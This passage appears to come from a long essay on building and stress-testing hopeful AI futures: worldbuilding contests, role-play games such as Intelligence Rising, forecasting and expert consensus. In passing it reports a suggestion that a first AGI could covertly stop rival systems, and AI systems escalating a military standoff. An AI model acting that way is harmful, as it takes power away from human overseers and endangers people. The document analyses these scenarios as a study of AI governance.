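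Two other institutions, liquid democracy and affinity cities, work alongside the markets. In a liquid democracy, people can hand their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on. Affinity cities are communities that people join because they share a culture or a goal. Wagner compared them to Próspera, a development in Honduras with permission to write many of its own regulations, but affinity cities would not need separate laws. He liked the idea that people could move to a society that suited them instead of fighting over the one they had. Riesen wondered about the second generation, such as a child who hates the water but grows up in a town devoted to surfing.

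Wagner expected good reforms to spread because countries compete for economic growth and each reform makes the next easier to pass. He acknowledged that many of these ideas were untried and had problems to work out. Having many cities and systems at once was attractive partly because people could test such ideas.

Midway through the story, a crisis called the "flash crash war" breaks out despite better institutions. American and Chinese forces are in a tense standoff, and both sides rely on AI systems to analyze sensor data and move units. Each system interprets the other side's movements as aggression and responds, and the responses escalate until both countries believe they are being invaded. Oatley was thinking of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. In her second story, two officials recall insisting that humans check the machines' reports.

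The fright leads to the Delhi Accords, a treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation but wider in scope. Governments run a joint project on AI safety, allow close inspections and control the supply of advanced chips. They keep the most capable systems inside closed laboratories while researchers work out how to align them, or make them pursue what people actually want. The treaty also limits inequality. If inequality passes an agreed level, governments tax the richest people and pay the money to the poorest.

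The team's most interesting argument is about why rival states would sign. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people designing a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they would have in it. Wagner thought rapid AI progress could put governments in a similar position, since none could tell whether it would come out ahead. People bargain more generously before they know who will lose. Wagner used his own profession as an example. As a student he would have welcomed a technology that designed satellites automatically, but as a working aerospace engineer he might petition his senator against it.

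This could work, but countries may already have some idea of where they stand. A country that has the leading laboratories or controls a critical step in making chips has good reason to think it is ahead, and would give up more than the others by signing.

### The same questions in other winning worlds

"Hall of Mirrors", which won a third prize, describes a much stranger world. Michael Vassar, a former president of the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devised most of it, with the AI ethics researcher Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith, who wrote the stories and music. The world has only one AGI, a DeepMind system called Siren, which composes music and has written books on a few carefully chosen topics. DeepMind screens people before letting them hear the music and monitors them afterwards. Narrower AI systems run nearly everything else, and they have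 sorted humanity into media bubbles. People in different bubbles cannot agree on what is real. Cryptocurrency has made fortunes so hard to trace that kidnapping gangs keep some of the best records of who is rich.

Conrad Whitaker, Dexter Findley and Tracey Kamande, a team in Nairobi, imagined AGI made safe by a good upbringing. In their world, more than 1,000 "digital humans" run on hardware that copies the structure of the brain, and people raise them like infants, with constant, kind attention. The team reasoned that such beings would feel human and would therefore have a human capacity for moral knowledge. That capacity may rule out an AI that turns everyone into paperclips, but humans have it and still start wars.

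| | Peace Through Prophecy | Hall of Mirrors | The Nairobi team's world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls AGI? | Governments, through a joint project | DeepMind | No single body; the AGIs have rights of their own |
| How did people make it safe? | Shared research, inspections, chip controls | Quarantine, with very little influence on the outside world | A caring upbringing and free discussion |
| How do people share wealth? | Taxes and payments when inequality passes a limit | Very unequally, though energy, food and travel are cheap and most people live with debts and steady new credit | Health and social benefits through "digital nations" |
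| How do people make decisions? | Prediction markets, delegated votes, affinity cities | Mostly locally; in America only a few companies can act on a large scale | In AGI-organised nations that anyone can join from anywhere |

Other winners relied on different safeguards. In "To Light", which took first prize, Mako Yass imagined tests that reveal an AI system's true intentions and expectations before its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. In "Crossing Points", by Namgyal, Hanschke and three teammates, AGI is so expensive that only a few companies have it, and international regulators can monitor them. The "Core Central" team, from two Cambridge research centres, imagined a single AI system for the entire world and shared second place.

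These answers depend on different facts about the technology. Regulation that relies on AGI's cost works only if AGI stays expensive, and Yass's tests work only if researchers can learn to read a system's intentions. People can't choose these facts by voting for a favourite world, but policymakers can use the entries as a list of questions to investigate.

The judges seem to have read some of the rules loosely. "Hall of Mirrors" has hundreds of millions of people trapped in pornographic virtual worlds under the effective control of AI, which many readers would call dystopian. Vassar considered the world close to a best case because medicine is better, fewer people die of overdoses and daily life is calm. The contest rules didn't specify for whom the future should be hopeful, and Namgyal and Hanschke's team spent several meetings on that question before they began to imagine one.

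### Playing on easy mode

Wagner was drawn into the argument over whether the organisers had assumed the hardest part was already solved. They required entries to be set in a world where AGI had arrived and things had gone well, a combination that many people who worry about AI doubt.

Some forum commenters thought the rules contradicted one another. One expected superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a couple of years of AGI, and so thought no plausible world could have five years of AGI and the same three great powers. An organiser replied that a rapid takeoff was not guaranteed. At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave about a 20 per cent chance that the gap between AGI and superintelligence would exceed 60 months.

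Another commenter worked out how five years could fit even into a fairly fast transition. In this scenario, the world economy doubles in eight years, growing about 9 per cent a year, and then doubles again in two. If "AGI" means the AI that exists halfway through the first doubling, six years remain before growth becomes faster still. A critic called Czynski objected that even this would disrupt geopolitics. The objection was reasonable, because in five years a country growing at 9 per cent would expand its economy by about a third relative to that of a rival growing at 3 per cent. The balance of power would therefore hold only if AGI spread quickly among the powers.

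Czynski also thought a familiar-looking future was dishonest, because a truly better world would shock people today as much as the present would shock Benjamin Franklin. Wagner replied that people in control of an aligned AGI could ask it to go slowly, with, say, 15 per cent growth a year for 30 years, though that would still multiply output about 66 times. Czynski objected that someone else would then build an AGI that moved faster. Another commenter suggested that the first system could quietly stop its rivals. This may be possible, but whoever controlled that system would effectively rule the world, and the uneasy balance between the US, the EU and China would mostly be an appearance.

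Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later became well known for his AI forecasts, made a more careful criticism. He had no objection to asking for good futures, but he argued that they depend partly on things nobody can change, such as how difficult alignment is, how fast AI takes off, and whether small disasters give warning of large ones. He thought entrants would assume convenient values for all of these without noticing, and that people who then used the worlds as plans would fail.

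He compared this to asking for optimistic stories about COVID in January 2020. Writers would have made the virus less infectious and masks more effective than they really were. A government that relied on their stories might have imposed lockdowns harsh enough to hurt people but too weak to stop the virus. Kokotajlo wanted the judges to penalise worlds set in "easy mode". Entrants could propose actions that were extremely hard to carry out, but should not assume good luck with the background facts.

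By this standard, "Peace Through Prophecy" has a problem, which its authors did not dwell on. Its treaty depends on a crisis that terrifies both superpowers but stops just short of war, the kind of lucky warning Kokotajlo had in mind. Wagner did admit to a different shortcut when he returned to the forum as a finalist. He said he had made the adoption of prediction markets look effortless and inevitable, when it would actually be a long shot that took many people's hard work. He hoped the story would inspire some of that work. He also observed that many entrants were gloomy about big companies and the climate but did not seem to realise that alignment was difficult.

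Vassar was more critical of his own entry, "Hall of Mirrors". In the episode about it in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* series, he called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as it does in his story and for people to handle it well enough to survive. He expected AGI to come much more slowly in reality, and humanity to survive for that reason. He put the chance that his imagined society would collapse before 2045 at more than 70 per cent, perhaps more than 80. He had tried to avoid any single assumption with a probability below about 10 per cent, but a story can meet that limit and still be very unlikely, since three independent assumptions at 10 per cent each have a joint probability of one in a thousand.

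The organisers answered complaints about probability by saying that worldbuilding is not prediction. Entrants' worlds had to be believable and internally consistent, but did not have to be the most likely ones. Wagner defended this with the example of a start-up whose business plan runs from a first private rocket to a colony on Mars. Such a plan is very unlikely to succeed at the time of writing, but people can use it to decide what to build next.

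This is a good answer to anyone who says that the worlds are improbable. It does not answer Kokotajlo, because a world can be believable and consistent and still turn out well through luck. An organiser agreed on the forum that the interesting cases are those that turn out well through people's actions, and said the team would consider adjusting the rules. The Institute kept the seven rules, but on 21 January 2022 it added a note to its announcement explaining that they should direct entrants' attention to how people might avoid wars, power upsets and catastrophes.

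The organisers did address the hardest step by first asking how AGI had remained safe, but they allowed only 250 words for the answer. In *Timeline to 2045* (2022), published on his blog dw2, the entrant David Wood credited a global AGI safety project built around principles from a 2021 book. An answer that short can name a solution but can hardly show that it would work. Because the rules guaranteed a bright 2045, no team had to consider that its solution might have failed.

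### The podcast and the courses

The Future of Life Institute had hoped that screenwriters and other storytellers would use the winning worlds. It made the podcast *Imagine A World* itself, releasing the first episode on 5 September 2023 and the eighth and last on 17 October. Each world that had won a first, second or third prize got one episode. Riesen asked the creators about daily life in their worlds and about the weak points, and Vassar gave his odds in response. Every episode carried a notice that the Institute did not endorse the ideas.

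For its next big creative competition, *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), the Future of Life Institute returned to the dangers of AI. More than 180 entrants submitted educational material about the risks of superintelligence.

The Foresight Institute has continued to work on hopeful worlds through its Existential Hope programme. It offers an online course in which an AI avatar guides students through building a future. In 2026 it also invited people to submit their worlds to a challenge, with winners due in mid-July. The reviewers looked for imagination, coherence, hopefulness and "ambition grounded in reality", by which they meant that a reader could trace a path from today to the imagined world. This last criterion is closer to what Kokotajlo wanted, though a traceable path can still depend on several strokes of luck. The avatar lets people build worlds without a team or a summit, but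 it could also make the results more alike if it leads every student through the same steps.

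## Testing hopeful scenarios with critics, role play and forecasts

The people who invent an imagined world usually think it is sound, because they stopped questioning some parts of it early on. Some organisers have therefore asked critics to attack their worlds, players to act inside them, or forecasters to estimate how likely the steps towards them are. Each group catches different mistakes. A critic may notice that two laws contradict each other. A player acting as a minister may discover a good reason to break a treaty that everyone admired when they read it. A forecaster may find the laws and the treaty sensible but still doubt that any government will adopt them.

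### Red teams and blue teams

For the 2019 summit, Gronlund scheduled a 90-minute session at four o'clock on Friday to test Earth 2045, the world participants were to spend that day building. Allison Duettmann and Lou Viquerat of the Foresight Institute were to lead it. After a short introduction to existential hope, red teams would look for weaknesses in Earth 2045 and blue teams would defend it.

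Someone who has just watched six colleagues present a healthcare system may be too polite to tell them it can't work, but assigning that person to a red team gives them permission to be blunt. The blue team is useful too, because if nobody answers an attack, the group won't know whether the builders could have fixed the problem.

Suppose a red team challenges a scenario in which three AI systems hold the world's heavy weapons. It asks what happens if the people in charge of the American system lose an election and refuse to hand it over, since no other force in their sphere could make them. The blue team replies that the system acts only on orders that a court has countersigned, and that European and Chinese inspectors check this. The red team then asks why the United States would let Chinese inspectors near the system that guards its nuclear weapons. Through this exchange, the builders improve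 their constitution for Earth 2045 or at least learn that it needs improving.

But the repairs make the world less likely, because the blue team's defence now works only if there is a court, a right of inspection and a government that agrees to inspections. The teams could easily overlook this because they are arguing about whether the world makes sense, not whether it will come about.

A red team also finds only the faults its members can think of in an hour and a half, and an eloquent blue team may persuade people to overlook a real one. There is no public record of the attacks, so it is unknown whether anyone noticed, for example, the conflict over medical data.

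### Acting inside the world

On Saturday morning, Shahar Avin was to run a 90-minute simulation in which groups of people living on Earth 2045 would pursue goals and report whether they had succeeded. Gronlund compared this to a quest in *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which players announce what their characters attempt and a referee decides what happens. Players in such a game try to get what their characters want rather than criticise the world, but they expose a fault in it when they manage something its builders never intended.

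Avin became interested in these games in July 2017, when he role-played the future of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with Michael Page and Owen Cotton-Barratt, the co-author of the paper on existential hope. This first attempt "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, a description of the later game by CSER, Avin's research centre in Cambridge.

By the end of 2019, Avin and his collaborators had run more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) described a game of four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In every turn, the players negotiated and then chose private and public actions. The facilitator decided the results, sometimes with a random number generator, and announced the new state of the world.

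The facilitators wanted players to be realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening in reality. Afterwards the facilitator revealed any secrets, and players could dispute how the facilitator had resolved their actions.

In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. By 2035, unemployment in their world was 17.1 per cent, but most people were content because of a basic income and other social services. Somebody had developed AGI, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. China was preparing to found a small city on Mars. A worldbuilder writing a hopeful scenario could have included the Martian city and people living contentedly without jobs, but might have left out an AGI whose safety was uncertain.

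Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting decisions in conflicts as evidence that acting out a situation can reveal more than thinking about it. Experts and novices both did very badly when simply asked to imagine themselves in the other person's position. When people took the roles and dealt with one another, their group decisions predicted the actual ones much more accurately. This makes sense, because one person can hardly keep track of how several parties will respond to one another's responses. The researchers could check those predictions against what had happened, but no government has yet faced a rival with AGI, so it is uncertain how far the advantage carries over.

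### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Free-form games are hard to compare because players can choose almost any role and do almost anything. In September 2019, Avin's group began turning theirs into a structured game called Intelligence Rising. Four teams usually play the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. CSER says a typical session lasts about four hours and has 4 to 12 players. Each round represents two years, and a game often covers 10 to 14 years.

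A set of slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, lays out one version of the rules:

- A round takes about half an hour. Each team takes two actions, at least one of them public, and assigns its AI researchers to new technologies or products.
- Teams have three kinds of power (hard, soft and cyber) and a budget.
- The facilitator rolls six-sided dice to settle each action, and a five or a six is a success.
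- A team wins if it safely develops a transformative technology. It also wins if one of its powers, or its budget, stays three points above the next highest for a full turn.
- Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if someone develops a transformative technology without enough safety measures.

One transformative technology is AGI as an agent with its own goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, the form AGI takes in Earth 2045.

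In the 2019 version, each researcher on a project added one die. If one successful die was enough, a project with one researcher succeeded a third of the time and a project with three succeeded about 70 per cent of the time. A team that wanted to be first therefore had a strong reason to take researchers away from its safety projects.

### How often the games ended well

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024; published in *Futures* in 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Three facilitators listed what they had learned from almost 200 hours of play, then grouped their answers. They had written records of only 17 of the games to help them remember.

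The facilitators did not report how many of the 43 games ended well. They wrote that "a handful of games" had given them some optimism, but most of the patterns they described are bad. Companies lecture governments about safety while neglecting it themselves. Governments respond to the last generation of products while companies work on the next. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and can fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacks the leader to stop it finishing first.

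Several teams often reach transformative AI together on the final turn. Each team then rolls separately to determine whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. If three systems each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being safe, all three would be safe about half the time.

Games went better when states worked together, for instance by sharing safety research or agreeing on common regulation. They also tended to go better when players paused development before reaching AGI or comprehensive AI services, which gave them time to check that the technology was safe. Players had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the problem early, built trust over years of game time and finished with a treaty that had strong verification.

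The facilitators came to believe that such a treaty should also guarantee the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Without that guarantee, the side that is behind may expect the winner to impose its values on everyone and may decide to fight first. Almost every game had at least one team that championed AI safety, which often helped but was never enough by itself.

Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or cheat, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheated. Even if nobody did, a dice roll typically decided whether the final AI was safe.

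No team in any of the games delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. This is remarkable because in at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

It is hard to know how much of this would apply to real governments and companies. Some of the plots follow from the rules, which allow a team to win by accumulating power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that companies usually did. The same three people helped to design the game, refereed it and interpreted the results.

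Most of the players were from Europe and North America. The facilitators report that China acted more consistently than the United States to reduce the risk, which reflects how Western players imagine China.

The players' refusal to delay is better evidence, since the rules allowed a delay and penalized everyone for an unsafe system. But they refused at the end of a four-hour game, when they knew they wouldn't have to live with the damage.

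Intelligence Rising starts from a race, and its designers did not build it to test a hopeful world, but a facilitator could adapt it to do so. For instance, the facilitator could start ten groups of players in the year 2035 of the Earth 2045 world and give each group three two-year rounds to reach the three-power treaty of 2041. If only one group succeeded, the treaty's true probability would not necessarily be 10 per cent, because ten groups of players are not a sample of real futures. But Earth 2045's builders could study what that group did and add it to their timeline.

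Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs the game, has also turned to narrower subjects. In SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge*, it presents Science 2030, a role play about the next five years of AI in science, with Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

### Two worlds for 2035

In August 2025 the Foresight Institute published AI Pathways, two scenarios set in 2035 that it wanted outsiders to critique. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing experts and revised them through several rounds of feedback. Each scenario has 13 named contributors. In a post on LessWrong, the institute called the scenarios starting points for stress-testing, "not predictions or endorsements".

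One is a world of Tool AI, meaning AI built to serve people's goals and not to pursue its own. Developers scale up powerful but often narrow systems, and society gets many of the benefits people expect from AGI while humans keep making the decisions. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens, though poverty remains a problem. These funds would serve some of the same purposes as Earth 2045's Windfall Trust without relying on companies to donate money.

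The main trade-off is between safety and speed. This world can last only if the tools are good enough for companies and governments to do without agents, or if the law stops them from building any. A company that expects its rivals to cheat will find it hard to hold back, as the players of Intelligence Rising did.

Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. This surprised a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had run a survey there in which only one of 39 people voted to ban AI agents. Someone from the project replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would let society develop AGI later, when better prepared.

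An interim arrangement doesn't need to last for ever, but the scenario now has to explain who decides when it ends, and companies will have a strong interest in ending it early.

The project team also asked Anthony Aguirre to stress-test the Tool AI world in a podcast, including its incentives, treatment of liability and plausibility. He knows the subject well, but a critic who disliked the idea would probably have pushed harder, since Aguirre had contributed to the scenario and had already argued for a similar future. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he wrote that AI must remain a human tool.

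The other world follows d/acc (decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, coined the term and contributed to the scenario. Communities earn money by selling services from their solar panels and batteries to the main electricity grid, and can disconnect from it during a blackout. Local container farms and seed co-ops supplement large-scale agriculture. Scientists divide their careers between universities, prediction markets, open-source projects and business.

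Petrini and Erkers explain how the energy part comes about. Equipment becomes cheaper, and communities find new sources of income, such as trading energy with their neighbours. The most successful projects sell services to the grid instead of trying to leave it, and use the income to fund their own development. The drawback is what the scenario calls "resilience inequality", where rich communities can afford several days of backup power while poorer regions remain vulnerable.

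The same forum reader criticised several details of the d/acc world, arguing that batteries are far too expensive at present to store several days' electricity and that container farms are inefficient if they use artificial light. Very small nuclear reactors could suit isolated places in Alaska that ship in diesel, but would struggle to compete with bulk power elsewhere. The reader also thought most scientists would rather specialise than maintain several careers.

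In this comment, one well-informed person did what the summit's red teams were supposed to do in an afternoon. The objection about batteries may weaken by 2035 if prices fall. The objection about container farms is harder to answer, because farmers who use lamps instead of sunlight have to pay for light that other farmers get free.

In an interview about the project on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Erkers discussed combining the two worlds. The combination seems attractive because d/acc would spread power while Tool AI would keep the technology under control, but as more people become able to build advanced AI, it gets harder to make sure they all build only tools.

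### Putting odds on a hopeful future

The Foresight Institute worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about key milestones in both worlds. The institute offered $5,000 in prizes to the eight people who wrote the best comments on them. According to Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, the competition ended in November 2025, but the questions remain open for forecasts until 2030.

Rewarding comments was sensible because judges can assess an argument within weeks but may have to wait years to score a forecast. Because of the closing date, the forecasts cover only the first half of the period to 2035, unless some questions concern later events.

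Forecasts can identify a step that makes sense to everybody but probably won't happen, which critics and role players are less able to do. But forecasts don't show whether anyone would enjoy living in the resulting world, and they are less informative about whether a step matters. For example, forecasters might give an 80 per cent chance to a milestone that does little to bring the hopeful world closer, and a 5 per cent chance to one that would be easy if a single government decided to try.

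In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop with about 20 participants, also called AI Pathways, to try to connect forecasts more directly to decisions. Gaia Dempsey, from the 2019 summit, was among those who gave feedback on the report.

The organisers started with four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI took off, whether one actor or several led, and whether laboratories and countries cooperated. Experts listed and ranked the developments that would push the world towards each scenario. For the top twenty or so, the group looked for American government policies or agreements between laboratories that could make a difference, then wrote forecasting questions about them. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster supplied the probabilities.

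One question was whether more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. An actor counted if it had trained a model with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the first transformative AI. The participants considered how policies on computer hardware would affect the answer. Their median forecasts were 51 and 68 per cent, and the lower figure is presumably for a world with the policies. The 17-point gap is more useful to a policymaker than either number alone, because it is an estimate of the policies' effect.

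However, the estimate is fragile. On average, only five or six people answered each question, so the median could shift noticeably if one or two of them changed their minds. Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience".

One group also wrote a story about a lasting pause in AI development. In 2026, terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in five countries with a mixture of real and faked material. The scandal persuades governments to cooperate, and the United States leads them to a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. China resists at first but joins in return for access to AI hardware supply chains. Like the winning contest entry "Peace Through Prophecy", the story relies on a crisis that happens to be large enough to prompt action but small enough to avoid catastrophe.

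The writers expected GPT-5 in mid-2025, and OpenAI released it that August. Their forecast for China was much less accurate. In their story, China is at least five years behind and has not trained a model as good as GPT-4 by the time of the pause, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models at that level by early 2025.

Anyone using the story as a plan would need to check which parts of it depend on this assumption. The treaty works only if China wants better access to hardware badly enough to accept limits on its AI. If Chinese companies can build strong models without that access, the United States will probably have to offer more.

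### Five milestones at 70 per cent

Suppose a hopeful world requires five milestones, and each is 70 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened. For Tool AI, an invented list might run as follows. Regulators agree on a test that separates tools from agents. One large country makes companies pay for any harm their agents do. Other large countries copy the law. Tools become profitable enough that companies don't miss agents. Finally, inspectors learn to detect secret agent projects. The chance of getting all five is:

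0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

Each step is likely on its own, but the whole path has only about a 17 per cent chance. This calculation is useful because a detailed story tends to seem more likely than it is. Even 17 per cent is too high if the imagined world also depends on something that is not on the list.

The calculation works only if each probability is conditional on the earlier milestones having been reached. Suppose forecasters instead look at the five milestones separately and give each 70 per cent. The whole path could be as much as 70 per cent likely if one political change would bring about all five, or close to zero if progress on some made others harder. To estimate the odds of a path, organisers therefore have to ask conditional questions, such as how likely the second milestone is by 2030 if the first has happened by 2028. But if the first milestone never happens, nobody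 can score the forecasts for the second.

Critics can also make a plan look hopeless by dividing it into smaller steps. If they split each of the five milestones into two equally likely parts, each part should get a probability of about 84 per cent, which keeps the plan's overall probability at 17 per cent. A forecaster who carelessly gives all ten parts 70 per cent will get an overall probability of 3 per cent.

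A path with a 17 per cent chance can still be a useful plan, because people can change the odds:

| What changes | Chance of all five milestones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% |
| One milestone rises from 70% to 90% | 22% |
| All five rise to 80% | 33% |
| Each has a backup that works half the time if the first attempt fails | 44% |
| The first three have already happened | 49% |

Backups work well here because they raise each step's chance of success from 70 to 85 per cent. In the invented Tool AI path, a country that fails to pass its liability law might get a similar result by requiring companies to insure their agents. A planner who draws only one route to 2035 may overlook such alternatives, and so may a forecaster who assumes every milestone on that route is necessary.

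People can also use the calculation to decide which milestone to work on. Raising a milestone's probability from 50 to 70 per cent multiplies the chance of the whole path by 1.4, while raising one from 90 to 100 per cent multiplies it by only 1.11. Other things being equal, people should work on the least likely milestone that they can influence. Kokotajlo's complaint about the 2022 contest applies to the milestones that nobody can influence, for which planners can at best prepare for bad luck.

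The value of a path also depends on what happens if it fails. This one has a 51 per cent chance of failing by the second milestone, when people may still have time to choose another. Some milestones are worth reaching even if the path fails. For example, a law that makes companies pay for the harm their agents do would help people even if no other country copied it. But stopping halfway can be worse than never starting. A country that gave up agents and then failed to persuade its rivals to do the same could fall well behind them, so it would need to decide in advance whether to carry on alone.

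## How mixed groups of experts reach a common text

Critics and forecasters can test an imagined world only once somebody has written it down. A single author can decide alone who owns the robots. A group of economists, computer scientists and novelists has to agree on an answer, vote on one, or find wording that lets everybody keep their own. Three groups went about it in different ways:

| | What went in | What happened to disagreements | What came out |
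|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Draft principles based on earlier reports | Participants reworded the drafts, then voted, with 90% support needed | 23 short principles |
| Positive AI Economic Futures (2020–21) | One premise: AI will be able to do most of what people now call work | Groups built separate worlds, and a few authors sorted the ideas afterwards | Six futures |
| "Core Central" (2022) | Seven ground rules and a questionnaire | Seven teammates had to give one answer to each question | One world |

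The organisers of the 2019 summit had relied on a lexicon written in advance and an hour-long session to merge the groups' work.

### Voting on every sentence

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California. Its staff had collected opinions about how to manage AI and condensed them into draft principles, which they revised after surveying the attendees. At the conference, small groups each reworded a few principles, sometimes producing rival versions. Everyone then stated which versions they supported. The Institute reports that it kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants agreed with.

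One principle calls for the prosperity that AI creates to be shared broadly, to benefit all humanity. It probably passed because it doesn't specify who pays, how much, or through which institution. Somebody who wants a global trust fund can support it, and so can somebody who expects cheap software to spread the benefits. Each added detail gives a few more people a reason to vote no, and at a conference of 100 people, 11 objectors are enough to block a sentence. The participants also had no consensus on how capable AI could become, so they adopted a principle against strong assumptions about its upper limits.

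Ninety per cent support for each principle is also weaker than 90 per cent support for the whole list. If every principle had exactly 90 per cent support and objections to different principles were unrelated, only about 9 per cent of participants (0.9²³) would accept all 23. The real share was probably much higher, because some principles must have passed easily and the same few people may have raised most of the objections. But the rule guarantees very little support for the list as a whole. It also gives little protection to professions with few participants. At a conference of 92 technologists and 8 economists, a principle could pass with every economist against it.

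### Putting economists and novelists together

Positive AI Economic Futures examined how an economy would function if machines did most of the work, a question the Asilomar sentence on prosperity leaves open. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Charles-Edouard Bouée, an adviser at the consultancy Roland Berger, launched it in April 2020. Both sat on the World Economic Forum's Global AI Council. In *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?*, Russell and Bouée assumed that machines will one day be capable of most of the work people do today, including every routine task, whether physical or mental.

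The hosts also had their own view of a desirable economy. They feared a world with a high standard of living in which few people had a useful role, and compared it to a cruise ship with humanity as the passengers. They wanted people to keep valuable and meaningful roles, inequality to be small and economic activity to be sustainable for the planet, and they gave full employment as one example of a good outcome. Anyone who looked forward to a world without jobs therefore disagreed with the hosts from the start.

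The guests included economists and science-fiction writers because Russell wanted each group to supply what the other lacked. He explained this in a World Economic Forum podcast, which Pomeroy published as a transcript titled *The promises and perils of AI*. At a dinner in Davos in 2015, distinguished economists who were supposed to discuss the digital economy stood up one by one to talk about AI and unemployment instead. Their worry impressed Russell, but their remedies, such as private unemployment insurance, did not. He thought economists tend to adjust a tax or an interest rate rather than invent new arrangements. Science-fiction writers do invent them, and some of their worlds seem pleasant to live in, but "as economies, they don't hang together", because people in those worlds would have reasons to stop doing what the plot needs them to do.

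The original plan was for participants to meet in person, but the pandemic moved the project online. Russell and Caroline Jeanmaire, who directed strategic research at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), ran the first workshop with a grant from Open Philanthropy, according to CHAI's *Professor Stuart Russell and Caroline Jeanmaire Organize Virtual Workshop Titled "AI Economic Futures"*. More than 150 people eventually took part in workshops or interviews, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Anna Salomons and the science-fiction writers Madeline Ashby and Ken Liu.

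### Five exercises over Zoom

The best-documented workshop took place in December 2020, with about 90 people. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, and his games partner Randy Lubin designed it. They had previously run a scenario-planning day about the future of work and given the results to science-fiction writers, who turned them into an anthology of 14 stories. They had two weeks to design this one because the hosts had already sent the invitations.

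Techdirt's *How We Created A Virtual Workshop To Help A Group Of Brilliant Thinkers* describes two difficulties besides the video calls. Scenario planners normally start from the forces driving change and follow them wherever they lead, so requiring a happy ending risks losing the surprises that make the method worthwhile. Happy endings can also be dull. The designers dealt with both problems by starting with broad questions, narrowing them over five exercises, and introducing some complications along the way.

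In the first exercise, small groups listed things that would become abundant in the new world, then things that would become scarce as a result. The internet, for instance, made information abundant and attention scarce. Masnick believed new jobs and businesses mostly come from the scarcities. To take an invented example, if AI made legal advice free, far more people would probably sue, and judges' time would run short.

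Next, each group designed a "dashboard" for its society. It chose the qualities that people should try to improve, then looked for numbers that could track them. A different group examined the dashboard and explained how pursuing those numbers could go wrong. For example, if a group measured justice by the number of disputes settled, its critics might point out that courts would start settling disputes carelessly.

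The third exercise was a story in four newspaper headlines. The first announced the last big hurdle before the good future, and the second a development that might overcome it. The third reported resistance, and the fourth showed that society had cleared the hurdle. The exercise gave the groups a plot and made them consider who would oppose their favourite future.

The groups then described the essential institutions, participatory organisations and social movements of their world. Halfway through, the designers announced that a major earthquake had left millions of people injured, trapped or missing and disrupted much of the infrastructure. The groups then considered how their institutions would cope and whether new ones would form. An imagined earthquake can expose some of the weaknesses a red team would look for, without embarrassing anyone. But it mainly tests whether a society can handle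 an emergency, and many imagined economies would more likely fail slowly, as people stopped paying for something or lost interest in doing it.

Ruth Hickin of the World Economic Forum designed the last exercise. She gave each participant a character from the future, and the groups discussed in character what they owed to society and whether they could find meaning in their lives.

The groups wrote their answers on shared slides, which contained instructions, an example and a blank template. One advantage over butcher paper was that the organisers could flip through the slides to see which groups were stuck without interrupting the conversation, and they kept a written record for later use.

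The groups criticised one another's dashboards but never had to adopt them or combine their worlds, so the day could end with as many good futures as there were groups. The designers considered the workshop a striking success and cited enthusiastic feedback. That is believable, and it is some evidence that people from very different fields could work together for several hours, though they did not have to choose between their answers.

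### Six futures in place of one

The final report, World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* (2021), describes six futures, which its writers chose or at least sorted. Catenacci's (2022) summary, also titled *Positive AI Economic Futures*, lists seven contributors, including Russell, Jeanmaire and the economist Daniel Susskind. The table combines details from Catenacci, from Russell and Susskind's *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (2021), and from a news summary, The Innovator's *Positive AI Futures And How To Get There*.

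| Future | What is good about it | How people might get there | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared economic prosperity | The world economy is ten times larger and countries share the gains widely | A global tax regime, better insurance against unemployment | Human skills could lose so much value that a few billionaires own nearly everything; countries find it hard to cooperate |
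| Realigned companies | Large companies build AI that benefits people, without excessive power | New ownership structures, updated antitrust rules | Digital markets tend to produce a few enormous winners |
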